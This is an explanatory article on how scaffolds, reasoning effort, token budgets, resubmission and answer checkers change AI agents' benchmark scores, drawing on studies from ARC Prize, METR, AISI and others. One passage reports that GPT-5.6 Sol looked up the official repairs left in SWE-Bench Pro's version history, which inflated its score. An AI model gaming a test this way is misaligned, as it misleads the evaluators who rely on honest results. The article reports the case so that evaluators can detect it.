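Some models now write their own tools in the middle of a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one example, a maze game with guards that the model played while able to run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and another script that compared its predictions with what happened.

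### Studies that found large differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published his hypotheses and design before collecting the data. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each, in three scaffolds:

- a plain ReAct loop;
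- a planner, an actor and a rater that share one task;
- a planner that writes a complete plan without tools, followed by an executor that carries it out.

At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. The true gap should be somewhere in between, unless the lost attempts would have gone better than the rest.

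The scaffolds also differed in their tools. The ReAct agent had a full web browser instead of the others' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Across both levels, excluding the faulty attempts, Opus's odds of a correct answer were about 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with the two elaborate scaffolds as with ReAct. Most of the difference is therefore between ReAct and the two scaffolds that had different tools, so the study can't separate the effect of planning and review from the effect of the tools.

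Comparing the two elaborate scaffolds avoids this problem. At Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with the planner and executor and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. At Level 1, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% with the planner and executor, much worse than with either of the other scaffolds. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore change a score by ten points or more, and which scaffold does better depends on the model.

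Starace also found that ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the others, and recovered less often from a failed call. He worked alone and turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. With extended reasoning on, reasoning models may do more of the planning themselves, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

The gap was even larger on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores for GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a scaffold that preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning effort set to "none" they were 35.2% and 96.7%,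 so the scaffold made more difference than the reasoning setting. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard scaffold's score compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the second score measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. An evaluator looking for the limit of Astra's capability would use the second. News outlets mixed up the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard scaffold. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, claims by its own figures to have raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

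*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites similar gaps in coding scores from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software repairs in a scaffold made for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. The paper acknowledges that these scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so the results don't show which parts matter.

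### Studies that found small differences

In February 2026, METR tested whether model developers' own coding scaffolds would raise its time-horizon results. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. To check how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, METR recalculated the time horizons on repeated random samples of the tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

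METR also checked whether it had treated the commercial scaffolds unfairly. It rescored some correct answers that its program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Raising Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. But developers design these products mainly for people who check in on the work, and nobody did so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the absent user further help. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts against giving up early, might improve the scores moderately.

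*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap approached statistical significance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, from 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode with one of the models.

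That factor may be too large. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with this model and took 18 steps per attempt, so its token total works out to only about 750 per step. That seems too low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and the history at each step. Goose may count tokens differently, and Vats and Golev list accounting differences as a possible cause. The third scaffold, OpenHands, used 841,000 tokens per solved task, which is much closer to OpenCode's figure.

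With both models, the scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose most often stopped when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of steps, and OpenCode often ran out of time. Each attempt was limited to 15 minutes, so the study hardly tested the parts of a scaffold that matter on long runs.

Most such comparisons don't account for how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, then compared it with the effect of changing the scaffold or the model. On their 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating the run. Changing the model reversed 26%. On a larger set of 447 tasks, they could usually rule out a difference between scaffolds of more than 5 points.

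They did find exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have been wrong about how well OpenCode works with the other.

On everyday tasks too, the choice of scaffold mattered much less on average than the choice of model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 errands, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, the scaffold with the highest average, but its lead over the next one was negligible. The scaffold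 made more difference for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 53% in Claude Code and between 62% and 65% in the other four.

Some of these failures had little to do with the main task. In the restaurant errand, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had used. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. An instruction to cite files might fix the mistake, so an evaluator should not count it as a limit on what the model can do.

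More elaborate scaffolds can also do worse than simpler ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three more elaborate scaffolds beat the simpler mini-SWE-agent with any model, and they did clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' own scaffolds with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's scaffold than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's scaffold.

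### What decides the size of the difference

The two sets of results are largely compatible. The largest gaps arise when one scaffold lacks something the task needs, such as memory in ARC-AGI-3 or, probably, suitable coding tools on HAL. The small gaps come mostly from comparing scaffolds that all give the model adequate tools. A bad scaffold can halve a model's score, but evaluators who already have an adequate scaffold shouldn't expect a similar gain from a more elaborate one.

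It also matters whether the agent can recover what it forgets. In a software repair, the files hold the current state of the work. An agent that has lost its early reasoning can reopen them and rerun the tests, which may be why mini-SWE-agent does well without compaction. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent's knowledge of the rules is only in its history and notes. If the scaffold deletes the history, the agent has to relearn any rules missing from its notes. Long research or negotiation tasks may be more like the game, unless the agent keeps good notes.

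A separate reviewer should help most when a task has no built-in check. If a program has good tests, the agent can learn from them much of what a reviewer would find. The game maker had no such tests, and no one noticed its main fault until a person tried to play.

Strong models need little scaffolding only on tasks well within their reach. In the published software repair results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the gap between the worst and best scaffold was about 16 points for GPT-4o, 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the Opus scores mix two versions of the model and were already between 73% and 78%, which left less room for a gap. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is much harder, with success rates below 25%. There, changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.7's result by 7.2 points and GPT-5.5's by 4.9, while changing the model in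 a single scaffold changed the result by 16.8 points.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding the faulty attempts, this held at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gap showed no steady decline, at 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. This matches Anthropic's experience that a reviewer becomes unnecessary on work the model can do alone but remains useful at the edge of its ability. Dangerous-capability tests usually use tasks at that edge, so an evaluator can't assume that the choice of scaffold matters less for a stronger model.

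The controlled studies largely don't test runs of many hours or days, so the evidence on those is mostly developers' accounts of their own products. Before concluding that a model can't do a long task, an evaluator should therefore try at least two scaffolds: a simple loop with compaction and retained reasoning, and a scaffold designed for that family of models. The evaluator should run each one twice on the development tasks to distinguish differences between scaffolds from ordinary variation. A notes file is worth adding if the transcripts then show the agent losing information, and a reviewer is worth adding if they show it approving broken work. More scaffolding is less likely to help if the agent fails to understand the problem.

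## Ways to spend inference compute

Once the scaffold works, the evaluator has to decide how the agent should use its tokens. Suppose the budget for repairing the accounting program is 10 million tokens. The model could write more reasoning before each action, or the agent could take more actions. It could also submit a repair, learn that it failed and continue from there. These options all use the tokens serially. The evaluator could instead use them in parallel, by giving ten fresh agents a million tokens each and picking one of their repairs.

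### Longer reasoning before each action

Many developers now offer a *reasoning effort* setting, with levels such as low, high and max. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the setting works in different models. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. Qwen3 stops reasoning at a token limit, and during training the developer of Kimi K3 penalised runs that went over budget. "High" therefore needn't mean the same thing on different models.

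The effort setting can also change how many actions the agent takes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, higher effort produced more tokens in about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it also produced more turns. Sun and colleagues saw the same on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, more effort raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily save money. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4.

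Running a model at higher effort often improves its results. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 11 of 20 episodes at low effort and all 20 at high effort. In a harder version, the number it completed rose from 2 to 18. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points.

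An evaluator can miss gains from extra inference compute by testing on tasks that are too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort levels on two tasks because it already had full marks at the default level. Mistakes in the scoring program had lowered its score on one task to 29 out of 31, which made it look as if there was room for improvement.

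### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

HAL, the public leaderboard for agents, is a common source for the claim that more reasoning can hurt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting for four models, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, chance alone would produce equal or lower accuracy in at least half of the combinations. The "high" setting for the three Anthropic models was also only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

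The evidence that longer reasoning does harm is better on tasks that researchers designed to provoke it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that someone has an apple and an orange, asked how many fruits they have, and surrounded the question with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but when the question included irrelevant probabilities, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. When models predicted grades, longer reasoning shifted them from sensible guesses towards plausible but misleading clues, though giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

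DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but that figure comes from sampling five answers to each question and comparing the shortest with the longest. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When Gema and colleagues asked R1 for more reasoning, the drop did not appear. Opus 4 got worse under both methods, which is stronger evidence that the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high.

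Agents can also fail at higher effort because they reason more but look around less. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only model in the teammates study that did worse at high effort. On 28 tasks, the agent could do its own job at both default and high effort, but it also had to notice a problem in the shared workspace that nobody had been assigned. It passed 52% of these runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace.

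A small drop between two single runs is much weaker evidence. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

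Higher effort can also inflate a score. The original SWE-Bench Pro left each program's version history in place, including the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Evaluators who see a gain from more effort should therefore check the transcripts for answers the agent looked up.

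### A longer trajectory

Giving an agent more actions helps if it has unfinished work or can still find mistakes. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this on searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish, it was told to keep working until its history reached a set length. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each increase up to 112,000 tokens raised scores significantly, but the increase to 128,000 did not.

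Li and colleagues forced agents to continue past the point where they would normally stop, so an agent with a correct answer might replace it with a wrong one. An agent that is simply given a larger budget can still stop once it has an answer. The plateau remained when the agent summarised its progress or received feedback from GPT-5. But the study left out methods that shrink the history, such as compaction, and the models it tested were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier. The plateau is therefore good evidence about the effect of accumulating history in the context window, but weaker evidence about a current agent that manages its context and can decide when to stop.

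### Several submissions within one trajectory

An agent that may resubmit keeps what it has learned. If a test rejects its first repair, it still knows the layout of the program and may now know which total is wrong. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the first submission succeeds, *q*₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in *k* submissions is

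1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₖ).

If useful error messages raise an agent's chance of success from 5% on the first submission to 10% on the second and 20% on the third, at least one of the three will succeed 32% of the time. Three independent tries at 5% would succeed only 14% of the time. But if the agent is stuck on a wrong idea and its chances fall from 5% to 2% and then 1%, the overall chance is 8%, and starting fresh would have been better.

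Telling an agent only that its answer is wrong still gives it information. On a question with four possible answers, an agent with four submissions can always succeed by elimination. Whether a test should allow this feedback depends on what the test is meant to show. Someone trying to break into a system finds out whether each try worked, so feedback is realistic in that test. A real user would not have a scorer's verdict on a research report. AISI's study of seven benchmarks included resubmission and feedback for agents.

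### Independent attempts

If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 5%, then *k* = 20 attempts all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts *pass@k*, or *coverage* when they average it over a set of tasks.

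In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard estimate that avoids plugging a noisy *p* into the formula. If *C* of *N* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*).

If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Assuming a success rate of exactly 20% per attempt would give 67%, and on average this shortcut underestimates the chance.

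The curve for a whole benchmark has a different shape from the curve for one task. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks have a success rate of 90% and the other 95 have a rate of 0.5%. The average is about 5%. If every task had a 5% rate, 20 attempts per task would solve about 64 of them, but here they solve only about 14, because the agent solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts and then has only hard ones left. It takes about 200 attempts per task to solve 65.

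*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how the failure rate, the chance that every attempt fails, falls with repeated attempts. On a single task, it falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, every further attempt halves the failure rate. The average over many tasks can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts *k*, if enough of the tasks have a success rate close to zero. For instance, if the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. An evaluator who wants to predict the effect of more attempts therefore needs the success rate on each task, because a forecast based on the average alone will usually be too optimistic.

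Brown and colleagues made repeated attempts popular in 2024. They had the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repeatedly try to repair real software faults from SWE-bench Lite. Each attempt was a full agent trajectory. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If every fault had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have solved 97%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

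On a fixed token budget, making more attempts means each one must be shorter. If one attempt with 10 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts with a million each are better only if each succeeds more than 3.5% of the time. If each succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, but at 2% it is only 18%. If the task can't be done in a million tokens, all ten fail. One advantage of short attempts is that the agent rereads less history. Without compaction, two runs of 100 rounds read about half as many tokens as one run of 200.

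Evaluators can vary the effort level between fresh attempts. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest level and started again at the highest only if the first result failed the benchmark's own scorer. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and the cost was 17.4% lower. At least part of the gain probably comes from having a second attempt at all, and a user wouldn't have the benchmark's scorer to decide when to retry.

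### Choosing an answer

A user with 250 candidate repairs has to choose one. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's tests both to pick out the successful repair and to score it, so a user with the same tests could reach 56% if the tests are reliable.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. With *p* = 5% and *f* = 5%, 10,000 attempts produce 500 right answers, all of which the checker accepts. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 500/975, or about 51%. In general, that probability is

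*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, the user gets a right answer 45% of the time, a wrong one 42% of the time and nothing 13% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the user always gets an answer, and it is wrong 49% of the time. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in 360 wrong answers. On a harder task, where *p* is 0.5%, only 9% of the answers the original checker accepted would be right.

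Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on short programming exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the checker and a much larger set to decide whether a program was correct. The more attempts a model needed before a program passed the checker, the more likely that program was to be wrong, because the exercises still unsolved by then were mostly hard ones.

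For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, they treated 58% of the exercises as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The checker accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. By the formula above, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy exercise and 37% of the time on a hard one. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise the share of exercises with a right answer from 56% to only 72%, and the other 28% would end with a wrong program that had passed. If the harm from using a wrong program is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one, further attempts at a hard exercise do more harm than good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

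*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that *f* depends on the model as well as the checker, and that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often. This and Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often can both be true, because stronger models give fewer wrong answers in the first place. For example, 71% of accepted answers are right for a weak model with *p* = 20% and *f* = 10%, compared with 95% for a strong model with *p* = 80% and *f* = 20%. An evaluator should still measure *f* again for each new model, because the old figure may be too low.

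Without a checker, a user can take the most common answer, but this fails when the right answer is rare. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy from majority voting, or from choosing with a separate model trained to score answers, rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and ten agents will rarely write the same code repair.

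Agents in 2026 still had trouble choosing the best of several attempts at a task. Li and colleagues found that going from one attempt to four raised coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, by roughly half on average, but none of their selection methods improved results by as much. They also report that models usually judged their own attempts more accurately than GPT-5 did, and suggest that a model can more easily assess work done in its own way. However, they scored these judgements only on correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would get full marks. The models may simply have been more lenient than GPT-5.

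Scores from a model can also be too close to separate good attempts from bad ones. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) looked at 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some of five runs succeeded and others failed. When a version of GPT-5.6 scored the runs, the median gap was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 tasks. When gaps are that small, a slight scoring error can decide which run the user gets.

### Which tasks have a reliable checker

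Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Some attacks have an equally clear test, such as whether a stolen password opens the account. In these cases *f* is close to zero, so even a checker that wrongly rejects half of the right answers does little harm, because the agent only needs about twice as many attempts.

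Software tests are less reliable. They can pass an incorrect program, for example because they don't cover an empty list or a very large input, and can also fail a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same repair. They also checked 122 competition programming problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected some supposedly correct solutions.

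For a research report, a business plan or a piece of creative writing, there is usually no automatic checker, and a model acting as judge is an imperfect substitute. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding more judges can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

The evaluator should therefore score repeated attempts according to what the user in the claim could check. If an attacker can see whether an attack worked, one success in 20 attempts counts as a success, and the evaluator can report coverage. If a user can't tell a good report from a bad one, the agent should choose one of its 20 reports, and the evaluator should score only that one.

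## Choosing the token budget

A token budget that is too small cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, while one that is too large makes the evaluator pay for hours of work by agents that are already stuck. To find a sensible size, the evaluator has to decide which tokens to count and then measure how the success rate changes with the budget.

### How to count tokens

Suppose the agent repairing the accounting program makes 100 calls to the model, and compaction keeps its history at about 100,000 tokens. The model rereads that history at every call, which takes about 10 million tokens in total. If it writes 500 tokens per call, it produces only 50,000. Evaluators could truthfully report either figure as the attempt's token use, depending on whether they count the tokens the model reads or only those it writes.

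Real agents read even more tokens for each one they write. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, working in Claude Code, read 15.31 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million, a ratio of about 760 to one. A cache supplied 99.3% of the input. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one. If 99% of the input in the accounting example is cached, the 10 million tokens cost about as much as 1.1 million fresh ones.

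The total token count is also a poor measure of how much work an agent did. Ten million tokens cover 100 calls with a history of 100,000 tokens, or 500 calls with a history of 20,000. The number of calls an agent can make within a fixed budget therefore depends partly on when the scaffold compacts the history.

Some budgets count only output tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on unsolved mathematics problems with a limit of one million output tokens per attempt (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). An agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 500 at each call could make 2,000 calls under that limit and read 200 million tokens.

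Using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case where removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to find out what was missing. An evaluator should record fresh input, cached input, output and cost separately, so others can convert the result to their own units.

Token use also varies widely between attempts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs could differ by a factor of 30. In its own coding experiments, a single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the error in predicting an unseen task's cost under other instructions and effort levels from 161% to about 36%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive problems vary most from run to run. A budget set at average use would cut off many attempts, especially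 at hard tasks, so the evaluator should base it on the longest useful runs.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

AISI's June 2026 study measured how scores change with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, on five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench, with 86 command-line tasks;
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software repairs;
- FrontierMath, with 12 expert-level mathematics problems;
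- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 specialist questions from many subjects;
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria.

They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One test is a set of 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

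All the models in the main experiment used the same ReAct loop and had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The budgets for the cyber tests were 50 and 100 million. The scaffold compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. In one condition, the agent received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. The cyber tests had only the condition with feedback.

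The study reports its results as a *cumulative success curve*. Let *sᵢ* be the best score that attempt *i* ever reaches and *κᵢ* the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. The attempt counts as zero before *κᵢ* tokens and as *sᵢ* from then on. With *N* attempts, the curve at *t* tokens is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (the sum of *sᵢ* over all attempts with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*).

If four attempts include one success after 1 million tokens, one after 6 million and two failures, the estimated success rate is zero for budgets below 1 million, 25% from 1 million up to 6 million and 50% from there on. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget. This works best if the agent can't see how many tokens it has left, because an agent that knows it has only a million may choose a quicker approach.

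The curve cannot fall, because it is based on the agent's best submission so far, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The curve therefore shows the score available to someone who can recognise a correct answer when the agent submits it.

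To judge whether a curve has levelled off, they calculate its slope at the maximum budget, or cap:

*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The slope *g* is the gain over the last doubling of the token budget, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Under this rule, growth is weak if *g* is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. A few late successes are enough to exceed that threshold. On Terminal-Bench, each model made 860 attempts, so three successes in the second half of the budget put it above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 120 attempts per model, a single late success gives a slope of 2.8. An evaluator who uses this rule should report the number of late successes as well as the slope.

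By this measure, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues then compared their budgets with those of published evaluations. The fourth column below gives the average gain across the six models. The last column divides that gain by log₁₀ of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

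| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

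Scores on Terminal-Bench rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third. If each further increase of that proportion added as many points, a tenfold increase would add about 9, close to the FrontierMath figure. Nobody has shown that gains would continue at that rate, but the small rise is only weak evidence that larger budgets have stopped helping on Terminal-Bench. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench do seem to have levelled off in this scaffold. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains varied widely between models.

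In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller, but they were measured from larger starting budgets. Public leaderboards for these benchmarks limit time or turns, not tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalent token limits as 0.9 to 7.3 million on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They measured the gain from the top of each range, while the July figure starts near the bottom. Terminal-Bench's time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours with a median of 15 minutes, so the bottom of its range is probably closer to normal practice for most tasks.

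The 25% is also probably a relative increase. The July post gives a similar figure, about 22%, for mathematics and academic questions. In the June study, the average success rate on FrontierMath rose from about 51% to 62.5% between 1 and 10 million tokens, a gain of 11.7 points, or 23% in relative terms. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was under 12 points, so a gain of 22 points would fit neither benchmark. If the 25% for Terminal-Bench is also relative, the success rate rose from about 53% at 1 million tokens to 66% at 10 million, with nearly all of the gain coming before 7.3 million. Both publications' results would then mean that an evaluator who stops these software tasks at 1 million tokens will miss a good deal of what the model can do.

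Outsiders often can't tell whether an evaluator has done so. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these seven benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Unused tokens, resubmission and fresh attempts

Agents often stopped with most of their budget left. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended when the agent repeated an answer. On Terminal-Bench, 66% ended this way and the rest ran out of tokens. A flat curve can therefore mean that the agent ran out of different ideas, or that the rule against repetition stopped it too early. A higher token limit would not have helped the attempts that ended in repetition, but a better prompt or a different scaffold might have.

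Letting agents resubmit helped on all five benchmarks. From the first submission to the best level reached, success rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

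On HealthBench, resubmission helped but larger budgets did not, which looks odd. Three submissions brought 90% of the gain, and for short answers they may fit within roughly the usual budget. The two analyses also scored the benchmark differently. The budget curve used the grade itself, while the resubmission analysis counted any grade above a cut-off as a success, so a slight improvement could turn a failure into a success.

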